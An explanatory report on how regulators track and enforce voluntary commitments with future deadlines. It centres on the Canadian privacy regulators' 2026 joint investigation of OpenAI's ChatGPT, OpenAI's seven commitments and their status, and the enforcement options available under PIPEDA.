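# Voluntary Safety Commitments with Future Deadlines: How They Are Tracked and Enforced, from Regulators' Practice to Frontier AI

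## What does it mean to close a finding on a promise?

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner found that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained early versions of ChatGPT, but he marked the complaint "conditionally resolved" because the company had promised further changes over the next six months. Regulators in many fields end cases this way. The regulator reaches a finding, a formal conclusion that a firm broke a rule or fell short of a standard. The firm makes a commitment, a specific action it says it will take. The regulator then accepts a deferred deadline, a future delivery date, and treats the matter as dealt with or nearly so.

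Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make promises with deadlines, covering how they will test for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. Usually no regulator is a party to these promises. Older regulatory practice offers a way to judge them, but only by analogy. The Canadian case concerned personal information, and a company's conduct in such a case is weak evidence of what it would do about a catastrophic risk.

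### From investigation to closure

A case normally starts when someone complains or the regulator decides on its own to investigate. Investigators collect documents, interview staff and sometimes test the product. They send the firm their provisional conclusions and recommendations, and the firm replies. It may dispute the conclusions and still offer to act. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI, for example, maintained that it already complied with the law in most respects, then negotiated extra measures. If the regulator accepts the offer, the two sides agree on a deadline, and when it arrives the firm supplies evidence that it has kept its promise. The regulator then closes the file or escalates by reopening the investigation, going to court or imposing a penalty where the law allows one.

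Some regulators accept a company's commitments before they reach any finding. In late November 2026, Meta signed a letter to Canada's privacy commissioner about users who could not get back into their Facebook and Instagram accounts, a problem that had led to 60 complaints, according to CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026). Under Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), the investigation stays on hold while the company carries out its commitments, and the commissioner will discontinue it only when he is satisfied that Meta has fulfilled them all.

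A commitment has three separate dates: the day the regulator accepts it, the day the firm must fulfil it, and the day someone confirms that the firm did. Suppose a hotel chain keeps a scan of every guest's passport indefinitely. On 1 March a regulator finds that this breaks the law. The chain promises to delete all scans more than 90 days old by 1 September, and the regulator accepts. The next morning's newspapers report the case as resolved, although every scan is still on the server. On 1 September the chain writes that it has finished. In November an inspector searches the backup drives and finds four years of passport scans.

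The Canadian labels distinguish a corrected problem from a promised correction, but only for readers who know what the labels mean. In *Types of dispositions*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applies "well-founded and resolved" to an organisation that broke the law and has since corrected the problem. "Well-founded and conditionally resolved" means that the organisation has committed to corrections that the office considers satisfactory. The office introduced this distinction in 2012. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the conditional label was for organisations that had agreed to act "within a specified period of time".

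That qualifier is easily lost in retelling. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada headlined its own news release, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026), with the claim that the investigation "leads to better protections". Much of this was true when the release came out, since OpenAI had already reduced the personal information in its training data. But the commissioner, Dufresne (2026), based his conclusion in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* on measures "that have been and that will be implemented", and some of the future measures were months away.

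The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule. When it finds a significant violation, it can send the firm a warning letter, followed by a close-out letter once the firm has corrected the violation. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) forbids staff to issue a close-out letter based on a firm's statement that action "will or has been taken". The firm must have made the correction and the agency must have verified it, usually by an inspection soon after the agreed completion date. FDA (2020) cited this rule to Gojo Industries, the maker of Purell hand sanitiser, explaining that it could not verify all of the company's corrections.

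Two American accident investigators also distinguish between accepting a reply and closing a recommendation. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Status Explanation* says that a recommendation stays "open" until the recipient has done enough to close it. The Chemical Safety Board closes one when it has evidence of appropriate action, and its statuses include "Open - Acceptable Response" for cases where the reply is satisfactory but the recommendation remains open. Neither board can compel anyone to follow its recommendations, so a regulator without strong powers can still refuse to treat a promised fix as a completed one. The Canadian office did this five weeks after the ChatGPT decision, when it found that X and xAI had broken the law with Grok, a chatbot whose image tool let users make sexualised deepfakes of real people. Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, an account by lawyers,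 reports that the companies promised safeguards but had not shown that they worked, and that the office treated the matter as unresolved.

### Four legal forms

How much a missed deadline matters depends largely on the legal form of the promise. The weakest form is the public pledge, which a firm makes without a regulator as a party. Anyone can criticise the firm for missing the deadline, but an authority, customer or investor who takes it to court generally has to prove that it broke some other law, such as a ban on misleading statements. A missed deadline alone rarely proves this, because a firm can make a promise honestly and still fail to keep it.

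A commitment recorded in a regulator's finding is somewhat stronger. The regulator has an agreed text with dates, and it can publicise a failure or reopen the case, but it may have no power to enforce the promise itself. Canada's federal office can make only non-binding recommendations, whereas its provincial counterparts can issue orders. To get a court to compel the firm, a regulator in the federal office's position will ordinarily have to prove the original breach, with the broken promise as supporting evidence at best. Meta's letter leaves the commissioner in an even weaker position, because he has yet to prove anything. If he decides that the company has fallen short, he must give it written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before he may continue the investigation.

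An enforceable undertaking changes what the regulator has to prove. The legal scholars Hardy and Howe, writing about Australia's employment regulator, describe it as a statutory agreement with an alleged wrongdoer that can end in court if the wrongdoer does not meet its commitments. The regulator then needs to show what the firm signed and that the firm did not do it, without having to prove the original offence. The British version works differently. According to the explanatory notes to the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*, a regulator may accept an undertaking only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and acceptance protects the firm from prosecution or a fine for the same conduct. If the firm fails to comply, it loses that protection and the regulator can again pursue the original offence. An ordinary contract can also make a promise enforceable, but usually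 only the parties to it can sue, and they must prove a breach.

A binding order is the strongest form because it does not depend on the firm's consent. Whoever enforces it has to prove that the order applied to the firm and that the firm disobeyed it. But the firm can first challenge the order itself. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a British Columbia court to review the provincial privacy office's demand for documents connected with a mass shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). That order sought evidence in a separate investigation unrelated to the ChatGPT commitments, but it shows that even the use of a compulsory power can be delayed. A firm that has signed an undertaking has already agreed to the terms, so it has much less to dispute.

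The word "voluntary" is a poor guide to which of these forms a promise takes, because it often describes only how the firm came to make the promise. In *Enforceable undertakings*, EPA Victoria, the Australian state's environment regulator, tells firms that they "volunteer" to enter an undertaking, that the agreement then binds them in law, and that the agency can start court action if they break it. Meta also "voluntarily agreed" to sign its letter, but it undertook to use "reasonable efforts", and the sanction the letter spells out is a resumed investigation.

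### Why regulators accept a later date

Sometimes a promise is the most that a regulator can get. In the Grok case, the Canadian office recommended that xAI suspend its image generator until the company could demonstrate safeguards. The companies refused, and the commissioner could neither fine them nor order them to comply. However, the companies did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*.

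Saving time and money is another reason to reach an agreement. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the joint ChatGPT investigation opened in May 2023 and its report came out three years later, after OpenAI had retired the models at issue. Meta signed its letter seven months after the commissioner opened his formal investigation, although his office had been pressing the company about the same complaints since February 2025. If a case is contested, litigation can add years to either figure, and the regulator pays its share of the legal costs from the same budget that funds its other cases.

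Some fixes also take time. The hotel chain could delete its old scans in a week, but a company that has to redesign how it gathers and filters data needs longer, and a regulator that insists on an immediate fix may get a cosmetic one. The Canadian offices allowed for this in their recommendations on ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI within three months for a plan, with milestones, for making the harder changes, and kept the right to accept or reject its proposed dates.

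Forsyth and Tepper (2024), who studied the use of undertakings against environmental harm, mainly in Australia, argue that undertakings are timely and cooperative and that offenders often go beyond basic compliance, paying to repair damage and prevent more of it. A fine alone does not repair the damage. The argument applies less well when the firm disputes that it did anything wrong, as OpenAI did, because such a firm has little reason to offer more than the regulator asks.

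However, a regulator that accepts a promise gives up some of its leverage. The firm wants the case to end, so the regulator can demand the most before it announces an outcome. Afterwards its staff move to other cases, and reopening this one means admitting that the announcement was premature. The regulator also loses the chance to set a precedent. Meta's letter contains no admission or finding, so other companies with the same practices can't learn from it how the law applies to them. And a promise about future conduct does little for people already harmed. Guests whose passports leaked from the hotel chain in February get nothing from a deletion in September unless the regulator also negotiates compensation. In Australia, some critics of undertakings object that regulators can press firms into broader terms than the law would support, while others object that a quiet agreement spares a business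 the court case that the public interest required.

A regulator can limit these losses by choosing carefully which promises to rely on and by reserving its right to act. FDA staff weighing a promised correction consider the firm's record, the risk from the product, whether the firm has documented its plan, whether it has made real progress against its own timetable, and how easily it could undo the fix. A seller can remove an illegal claim from a website today and restore it next month, so the agency may decline to close a case on that kind of correction alone. The same caution seems apt for a software setting. If the agency relies on a promise, its manual recommends a letter recording that reliance, which may also warn that FDA can act without further notice if the violation persists. The firm then gets time to make the correction, and the regulator loses little. The arrangement is much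 worse when the regulator announces a result on the day of the promise and has no power to enforce the promise later.

### Five questions to ask of any commitment

The same five questions apply to a privacy commitment, an aircraft repair or an AI developer's safety pledge. The answers can differ within a single document, as they do in Meta's letter.

1. Is the action specific? An inspector can establish whether a hotel chain has deleted its old scans. Meta's commitment to "continue its efforts" to enforce its rules more accurately is one that the company could hardly fail.
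2. Is it dated? Meta has six months from signature, which puts the deadline in late May 2027.
3. Who checks? It may be the firm itself, the regulator, or a tracker, meaning any person or body outside the firm that records whether it keeps its commitments. For Meta the checker is the commissioner.
4. What evidence must the firm supply? A letter announcing completion is the least demanding kind, and test results or access for an inspector are worth far more. The commissioner may request information and documents from Meta, provided that they relate to the commitments.
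5. What follows a miss? The legal consequence, or backstop, may be a fine, a court order or a reopened case. In Meta's case it is 30 days' notice and then, if the commissioner chooses, more investigation.

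## What did OpenAI promise Canada's privacy regulators, and by when?

OpenAI made seven commitments to four Canadian privacy regulators, with deadlines up to 6 November 2026. Most concern notices, explanations and reports. OpenAI says its largest change, a filter that masks personal information in training data, was already in place when the regulators published their findings on 6 May. The company appears to have met one commitment early and says it has met another. There is no confirmation that it has met the other five.

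### The investigation

The case began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. In May his office closed that complaint and began a wider investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators pooled staff and expertise, but each had to apply its own statute.

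The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT when the investigation began. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators tested both in the federal office's laboratory, where they created accounts, exported data and questioned the chatbot as ordinary users would. They also interviewed OpenAI employees. Much of the remaining evidence came from written submissions by the company's lawyers, including the results of OpenAI's own evaluations of its safeguards, according to the regulators' joint report.

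OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Investigators tried these models themselves but did not test GPT-5 or the other successors. They did consider whether the safeguards OpenAI described for the newer models were adequate, but relied largely on what the company told them. The evidence that OpenAI broke the law is therefore firmer than the evidence that it has fixed the problem.

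The joint report covers seven issues:

1. **Appropriate purposes.** The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose. But OpenAI had gathered far too much, including material from social media and discussion forums that could reveal people's health or political views or contain information about children.
2. **Consent.** More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from automated collection on the public web, and OpenAI had no valid consent to use the personal information in it.
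3. **Openness.** From OpenAI's explanations, people would not necessarily have understood that the company might train a model on their blog or forum posts.
4. **Accuracy.** OpenAI had not assessed how accurate ChatGPT was in general when it answered questions about people, and it gave users too little warning of errors.
5. **Access, correction and deletion.** Users who asked for their data got files that were hard to read. OpenAI would correct or block information only if it could verify that the information related uniquely to the person asking, which it often could not do.
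6. **Retention.** OpenAI released the models before it had finished a policy on how long to keep personal information, and it had no schedule for deleting raw data from the web.
7. **Accountability.** The company launched ChatGPT without first dealing with accuracy and retention.

OpenAI disputed the findings, arguing that it could rely on implied consent to use information from public websites. It also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction, saying that it had no employees or establishment in Canada before it released ChatGPT there on 30 November 2022, and that privacy law does not cover a chatbot's answers when people use them for personal purposes. It separately challenged the jurisdiction of British Columbia's office. The regulators answered that OpenAI had a real and substantial connection to Canada because it offered its service and had users and paying subscribers there.

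OpenAI and the regulators also disagreed over a press interview. One of OpenAI's co-founders had said that the company's biggest worry before launch was that the model made things up, but that it went ahead because its limited tests suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than rival models. OpenAI did not deny the statement but said the regulators should not rely on it. The regulators still cited it as evidence that the company had known about the risk and released the product without proper safeguards.

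Despite these disputes, federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne said OpenAI had engaged in good faith throughout, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

### What OpenAI said it had already done

In reply to the regulators' preliminary report, OpenAI listed ten measures it had taken during the investigation. One was retiring the two models. The most important was the filter, which detects names, phone numbers and other personal details in scraped and licensed data and masks them so that models do not learn from them. OpenAI said it also runs the filter over users' chats before using them in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adjusts how a model responds.

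Several measures dealt with errors about people. OpenAI had added a web search feature that cites its sources, so users can check its answers. When someone asks for a correction, the company can now steer the model to search for current information about that person. It can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking other information about them. For GPT-5, it introduced tests in which the model answers factual questions about people and writes short biographies of notable figures, and it began publishing accuracy results. Other changes included a clearer automatic email for people who request their data and formal retention rules.

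These measures are easy to confuse with the promises. BetaKit listed the filter among the things OpenAI "has committed to", although the company had told the regulators that it used the filter throughout the development of its current models. Someone tracking OpenAI's commitments from that article would record the filter as still to be delivered.

The regulators had better evidence for some of OpenAI's claims than for others. During the investigation, OpenAI said it periodically reviewed whether it still needed its training data. It supplied no internal policies or other documents to support this, and the regulators could not tell whether the process was formal enough. OpenAI later promised to "continue" this process.

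### The seven commitments

The deadlines run from the publication of the joint report on 6 May 2026, so "within three months" means by 6 August and "within six months" means by 6 November.

| Due | What OpenAI promised | How specific is it? | Who can check, and how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish a bilingual Canadian blog post about its privacy practices and promote it in Canadian media | The topics are fixed, but the amount of promotion is not | Anyone, by reading the post |
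| 6 August 2026 | Tell signed-out web users, before their first prompt, that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information | Very specific about content, place and timing | Anyone, by opening ChatGPT without signing in |
| 6 August 2026 | Expand a help article to explain the sources of training data more fully in plain language | Loose, since almost any fuller explanation would qualify | Anyone, by comparing versions |
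| 6 November 2026 | Make data exports easier to use and tell people how to challenge what they contain | The instructions are specific, but "user-friendly" is a matter of judgement | Account holders, by requesting an export |
| 6 November 2026 | Report to the regulators on controls that keep retired datasets out of active model development, respect people's legal rights over the data, and keep reviewing whether to retain it | The report is specific, but "strong" controls are a matter of judgement | The regulators, from OpenAI's report |
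| 6 November 2026 | Test a safeguard that makes models refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's minor relative | The test is specific, but it has no pass mark | The regulators, from evidence that OpenAI supplies |
| Every quarter until OpenAI has met all the others | Send the regulators detailed submissions and corroborating evidence | Specific about content, with no date for the first report | The regulators |

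The agreed terms set no penalty for missing any of these dates. The federal office said it would work with OpenAI until the matter was finally resolved. Quebec's regulator left open the possibility of further investigation or orders.

The commitment on children is the easiest to misread. OpenAI promised to test a safeguard but said nothing about deploying it. If the test showed that the model also refused many harmless questions about famous families, OpenAI could drop the safeguard and still have kept its promise. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, a backgrounder for the public, says that OpenAI would test protective measures "to ensure that the models refuse" such requests, which a hurried reader could take for a promise of a working safeguard.

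The dataset commitment applies only to "future datasets collected lawfully". It does not cover the data OpenAI had already scraped, which led to the finding of overcollection. The federal office accepted that OpenAI could keep future datasets as a historical record for scientific purposes after it stopped training on them, provided that the company prevented their use in model development.

Quarterly reporting is the most useful of the seven commitments because OpenAI must produce evidence without being asked, whereas under Meta's letter the commissioner has to request documents. But OpenAI did not promise to publish its reports, so outsiders may never see them. The reports also stop once OpenAI has met the other commitments. It is unclear when that would be, since one of them is to "continue" reviewing datasets, which has no natural end.

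The federal office also relied on an expectation that is not among the seven commitments. It treated the problems with correction and deletion as conditionally resolved on the "understanding" that OpenAI would keep devoting resources to better solutions where full correction or deletion is impractical. This expectation has no deadline, and it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

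### How the promises differ from the recommendations

The regulators had asked for much more. They wanted a plan to limit personal information in training data to what OpenAI could show was necessary, including an end to collection from sources such as social media and discussion forums. They also wanted a permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT about the consequences of sharing sensitive information, while OpenAI promised the blog post and a notice for people who use the website without signing in.

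The regulators recommended that OpenAI measure how often ChatGPT was right about people, or hire a qualified outsider to do so, and tell users the result in the interface. OpenAI had already introduced tests and a search feature, and its new promise on accuracy was to link from the blog post to an updated help article, "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" The regulators also asked for a plan to obtain valid consent in future, but none of the seven commitments provides one.

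The regulators' most ambitious recommendation was that OpenAI "untrain" its models, so that they no longer used personal information collected without consent, or show that this was impossible. OpenAI replied that untraining was not currently feasible. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical weights, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one web page spreads through the whole model. The company has no record of which page changed which weight. It therefore blocks a person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training. The federal office accepted that, given these technical limits, OpenAI's measures now gave people an adequate way to request deletion.

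The regulators acknowledged that the commitments "vary in many respects" from their recommendations, and said they had assessed whether the commitments met the intention behind each one. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because they made their recommendations before they received OpenAI's full account of its new safeguards, and a company that masks personal details before training has less need to avoid every forum where those details appear. But the outcome then depends heavily on how well the filter masks those details. The federal office expected it to limit personal information "significantly", so some would remain in the training data.

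### Why the four regulators reached different conclusions

The federal office found the whole complaint conditionally resolved. Under the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, a company can sometimes rely on implied consent, inferring people's agreement from the circumstances. It generally cannot do so if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the use. OpenAI could not rely on implied consent to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the training data included sensitive information and people would not reasonably have expected that use.

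By 2026, the federal office believed the circumstances had changed. The filter had removed much of the sensitive information. The public had learned more about how companies train chatbots, and OpenAI's promised notices would teach them more. Retiring the old models had also ended the overbroad use of data that the regulators had found. The blog post and the notices therefore carry more legal weight than their modest content suggests, because they help lead people to expect training on public data. Awkwardly, this means a company can move closer to compliance partly because it continued a practice long enough for the public to notice.

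The British Columbia and Alberta privacy offices could not adopt this reasoning. Law scholar Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* points out that neither province's law recognises implied consent. Both laws do allow "implicit" or "deemed" consent, but OpenAI's practices did not meet the conditions for it. Both offices concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. They welcomed the company's changes but marked the complaint unresolved. Meeting all seven commitments on time would not change the finding in either province, because none of them supplies the missing consent. The two offices still joined in monitoring the commitments, and their conclusions in the joint report include no order against OpenAI.

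According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, British Columbia's law defines the duty of accuracy more narrowly, so the province's privacy office found a breach only where someone used ChatGPT's output to make a decision about a person or where the output went to another organisation.

Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, found the issues of appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved. It left the issue of consent unresolved. It made no finding on openness or accuracy, because Quebec's law differs significantly from the other jurisdictions' laws on those points.

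The official summaries differ on whether retention is still unresolved in Quebec. The backgrounder from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists consent as Quebec's only unresolved issue, as does BetaKit's article, but the overview published the same day also lists retention. In the full report, which the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia also published, Quebec's regulator concluded that OpenAI's retention practices still broke the law despite the company's new measures, so the backgrounder is incomplete.

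The disagreement concerns the retired datasets. Quebec's law requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once the information has served the purpose for which it was collected or used. OpenAI wanted to keep old datasets as a scientific record and argued that this was connected to the purpose it had disclosed to users. The regulator replied that OpenAI had not told users about this purpose specifically enough when it collected their information. OpenAI also offered to tell users who asked how long it kept their data, but the regulator considered this insufficient.

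In its own news release, the Commission d’accès à l’information's *Résultats de l’enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026), the Quebec regulator set out four additional recommendations. OpenAI should:

- take reasonable steps, when it collects data, to make sure that the people concerned have been informed or have consented where the law requires it;
- warn users of the free web version that it may review their chats and train on them;
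- turn off training on users' chats by default;
- tell users if it keeps their information as a historical record, or else destroy or anonymise it.

The notice for signed-out users closely matches the warning that Quebec requested. None of OpenAI's seven commitments covers the default setting.

### What has OpenAI delivered?

All the fixed deadlines have now passed. OpenAI expanded its help article, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, before the 6 August deadline. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said only that it used information "freely and openly accessible on the internet". By 21 July 2026, it had added that this may include public forums, blogs and posts, and gave the example of someone who takes part in an online discussion. The addition closely answers the regulators' complaint that people could not tell what might happen to such material, although the article does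 not mention social media by name. It also shows that OpenAI still treats forums as a source, contrary to the original recommendation.

The company changed another sentence in the same article. In 2025 it stated that it did not "intentionally collect personal information" to train its models. In the newer version, it says only that it takes steps to reduce the processing of personal information. This is more consistent with large-scale scraping and gives readers a better idea of what the company does. The exact dates of these edits are unknown, so OpenAI may have made some of them before it gave the commitment.

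There is less evidence that OpenAI published the blog post. A company spokesperson said it had, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026), but a brief search did not find the post.

By August 2026, OpenAI had apparently not changed its general practice in response to Quebec's request for a different default setting. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI told individual users that ChatGPT improves through training on their conversations "unless you opt out", while business customers are excluded unless they opt in. The page is not specific to Quebec, so OpenAI may treat users there differently. Keeping the default would not break a promise, because OpenAI never agreed to this recommendation.

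If the reporting periods run from 6 May, OpenAI's first quarterly report to the regulators was due around 6 August and its second around 6 November. A brief search of news coverage found neither report, nor any update from a regulator on OpenAI's compliance. This is weak evidence that OpenAI failed to report, since it promised to send the reports to the regulators and could have done so without announcing it.

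It is also unconfirmed whether OpenAI introduced the notice for signed-out users, improved its data exports, reported on its dataset controls or tested the safeguard for children. Anyone can check the notice by opening ChatGPT in a browser without signing in, and an account holder can check the exports by requesting one. The public depends on OpenAI or the regulators to disclose what happened with the dataset controls and the safeguard test.

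## What can Canadian regulators do if a promise is not kept?

If OpenAI has missed one of its commitments, Canada's federal privacy commissioner can publicise the failure, audit the company, open a new investigation or ask the Federal Court for an order. He cannot himself fine OpenAI or order it to do anything. His right to go to court on the existing report runs out around 6 May 2027, six months after the last fixed deadline. In court, he would have to prove that OpenAI broke privacy law, not just that it broke a promise. The regulators in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have stronger powers, but they issued no orders in the joint report.

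### The route to the Federal Court

The commissioner works under Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000). Section 13 gives him one year from the start of a complaint to report his findings and recommendations, but the ChatGPT investigation took three. He may ask the firm to tell him by a set date what it has done about his recommendations, or why it has done nothing. If the firm refuses to act, only a court can compel it, and only after someone applies for a hearing under section 14.

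At the hearing, the court examines the company's conduct and takes a fresh look at the evidence, with the burden of proof on the applicant, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's guide for complainants, *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA*. Because the hearing is not an appeal against the commissioner's report, OpenAI could repeat all its arguments about consent and jurisdiction. A missed commitment would help the commissioner show that a problem persists, but some of the commitments don't correspond to any specific legal duty. For example, PIPEDA does not require a company to test a safeguard for the children of public figures, so failing to run that test would not in itself break the law.

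The evidence is also ageing, because the investigators tested only models that OpenAI has since retired. A judge deciding whether to order changes to the company's current practices would want evidence about its current models.

Not every finding can go to court. Section 14 of PIPEDA allows court applications under the rules on appropriate purposes, consent, openness, accuracy, access and retention. It covers only one clause of the accountability principle, clause 4.1.3, which concerns information that a company transfers to someone else for processing. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI had broken the accountability principle by launching ChatGPT without first dealing with accuracy and retention. That finding probably can't support a court application by itself, although the accuracy and retention problems can.

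If the applicant wins, section 16 allows the court to order the company to correct its practices and publish a notice about the corrections. The court can also award the complainant damages, including for humiliation. The section does not provide for fines.

The commissioner can apply to court over the ChatGPT complaint without anyone's consent, though this is less obvious from the law than it should be. Section 15 lets him apply with the complainant's consent, but only over a complaint he did not initiate. He initiated the ChatGPT complaint himself, after closing the individual's complaint that had started the affair. However, section 14(3) extends the complainant's right of application to complaints that the commissioner initiated, and the later provisions on compliance agreements mention applications he makes under section 14(1). Read together, these provisions make him the complainant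 in his own cases.

Members of the public are in a weaker position. The office closed the original complaint in May 2023. If it sent the complainant a notice of discontinuance then, the one-year period for applying to court ended in 2024. Anyone else would have to file a new complaint. The commissioner could discontinue it because he had already reported on the matter, but the notice of discontinuance would give that person a year to apply to court. If he declined to investigate in the first place, the person would not get that opportunity.

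The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada does use the courts. In February 2020, more than nine months after its April 2019 report, it applied for a hearing in a case against Facebook over the disclosure of users' information to outside apps (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020). The Federal Court dismissed the application in 2023, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in September 2024, more than five years after the report. *Federal Court to determine whether third party consents violate PIPEDA* (Irving, 2025) describes a later case against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. The office found in February 2024 that Aylo could not rely on attestations of consent, and about a year later it announced that it would go to court to make the company follow its recommendations.

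### How much time does a late discovery leave?

A complainant must apply within one year after the commissioner sends his report. If he sent the ChatGPT report on the day he published it, 6 May 2026, the period ends around 6 May 2027. The time left depends on when he learns of a failure:

| Date of discovery | Time left to apply |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2026, the first deadline after publication | Nine months |
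| 6 November 2026, the last fixed deadline | Six months |
| 6 February 2027, when a third quarterly report would be due | Three months |
| 1 April 2027 | Five weeks |
| After 6 May 2027 | None, unless the court allows more |

The February date assumes that OpenAI's reporting periods run from publication. It matters because a report sent on 6 November might be too early to include full evidence on commitments due that day. The regulators would then need time to read the next report, ask questions and perhaps test the product. If the office started preparing a case only on 6 November and took as long as it did with Facebook, the case would be ready in mid-August 2027, three months too late.

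The court can extend the period for applying. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, judges consider whether the applicant intended to apply in time, how long an extension is needed, whether it would prejudice the other side, and whether the applicant has an arguable case. A regulator that has accepted a promise may have trouble with the first factor. For example, a commissioner who believed until June 2027 that OpenAI had kept its word would struggle to show that he had intended to apply in May.

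He has two other options, neither of which depends on the May deadline. Section 11(2) allows him to initiate a new complaint if he has reasonable grounds. That would lead to a new report and another year to apply to court, but the last investigation took three years. He can also audit a company's handling of personal information if he has reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law. In an audit, he can summon witnesses, demand records and enter business premises. This is probably his best way to check a doubtful quarterly report, since he would not have to rely on what OpenAI chose to send. But an audit ends in more recommendations, which the company is again free to reject.

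### What would a compliance agreement add?

PIPEDA has a stronger instrument for promises about the future, the compliance agreement. Under section 17.1, the commissioner may sign one with an organisation if he has reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law or is likely to. The agreement may contain any terms he considers necessary to ensure compliance. Parliament created the power in the Digital Privacy Act of 2015, and the office first used it with Compu-Finder, a company that had sent promotional emails and could not show that it had consent to use many of the addresses. That agreement contained more than ten remedial measures, according to Mondaq's *Office Of The Privacy Commissioner Announces First Investigation*.

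A compliance agreement, which is a form of enforceable undertaking, would strengthen the commissioner's position because he would have to prove a breach of the agreement rather than a breach of privacy law. If he concludes that a company is not complying with the agreement, he must notify it and may then ask the court to order it to comply. Suppose OpenAI had promised in such an agreement to put a notice on the signed-out version of ChatGPT by 6 August, and had missed the deadline. The commissioner could file the agreement with a dated recording of the website showing no notice, and the court would not first have to decide whether training on public web pages requires consent.

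Second, it gives him more time, because he has a year to apply from the date of his notice of non-compliance, whatever the date of the original report. If he discovered in September 2027 that OpenAI had never improved its data exports, and sent the notice that month, he could apply until September 2028. With only a conditionally resolved finding, his deadline would have passed four months before he discovered the problem.

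In return, the commissioner may not take the matters covered by the agreement to court under the ordinary route while it is in place, and he must ask the court to suspend any application he has already made. If the company breaks the agreement, he can revive the old case or ask the court for an order to enforce the terms. Individuals keep their own right to apply to the court, and prosecutors can still pursue offences under the Act. The agreement also requires the company's signature, which a company that disputes the findings has good reason to withhold. Breaking the agreement carries no automatic penalty, so the commissioner must go to court before the company can be legally compelled to comply.

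There is no sign that OpenAI signed a compliance agreement. In the joint report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada set out the company's commitments and its own conclusion but did not mention such an agreement. An unpublished one may exist, because PIPEDA generally requires the commissioner to keep what he learns in his work confidential unless he judges that disclosure is in the public interest. But he would have had good reason to announce an enforceable agreement with the report, so he probably does not have one.

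The Privacy Commissioner could still ask OpenAI for a compliance agreement. His finding that OpenAI broke the law gives him the reasonable grounds that section 17.1 of PIPEDA requires. Until May 2027, he can offer OpenAI a choice between signing and defending itself in court, though the threat of court is weaker after that.

### What the labels mean, and who follows up

The office introduced the "conditionally resolved" label in 2012, three years before it could sign compliance agreements. Until then, "well-founded and resolved" had applied to organisations that had broken the law and committed to follow the office's recommendations. IAPP reported that such cases would now be labelled "well-founded and conditionally resolved", while the old label would apply only to organisations that had demonstrated a correction before the finding. "Well-founded and resolved" could therefore refer to a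 promised fix in a decision from 2010 and a completed one in a decision from 2020.

The new label was even harder to enforce when it first appeared than it is now. The version of PIPEDA in force from 2011 gave complainants only 45 days to apply to court (Government of Canada, 2011). Under that rule, the period for the ChatGPT report would have ended on 20 June 2026, before any of OpenAI's three-month or six-month deadlines. The 2015 reform extended the period to a year, which is enough for a six-month promise but not for a two-year one.

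The label "conditionally resolved" can also cover both finished and unfinished work. After a ransomware attack, Agronomy Company of Canada, an agricultural business that had stored sensitive client information without adequate controls, "implemented, or agreed to implement" a set of security measures. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada marked that part of the complaint conditionally resolved, according to its *2022-2023 Annual Report to Parliament* (2023), but the label alone does not show how much of the work remained.

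A compliance monitoring unit in the office checks whether companies meet their commitments on schedule, including those made in binding agreements and those made by simply accepting a recommendation. The unit received four new PIPEDA files in 2022–23. In its annual report, the office described two files it closed that year but did not say how many promises were outstanding or how many companies had missed a deadline. Those figures are not enough to calculate a completion rate, and four new files a year would be too few to predict how a company like OpenAI will behave.

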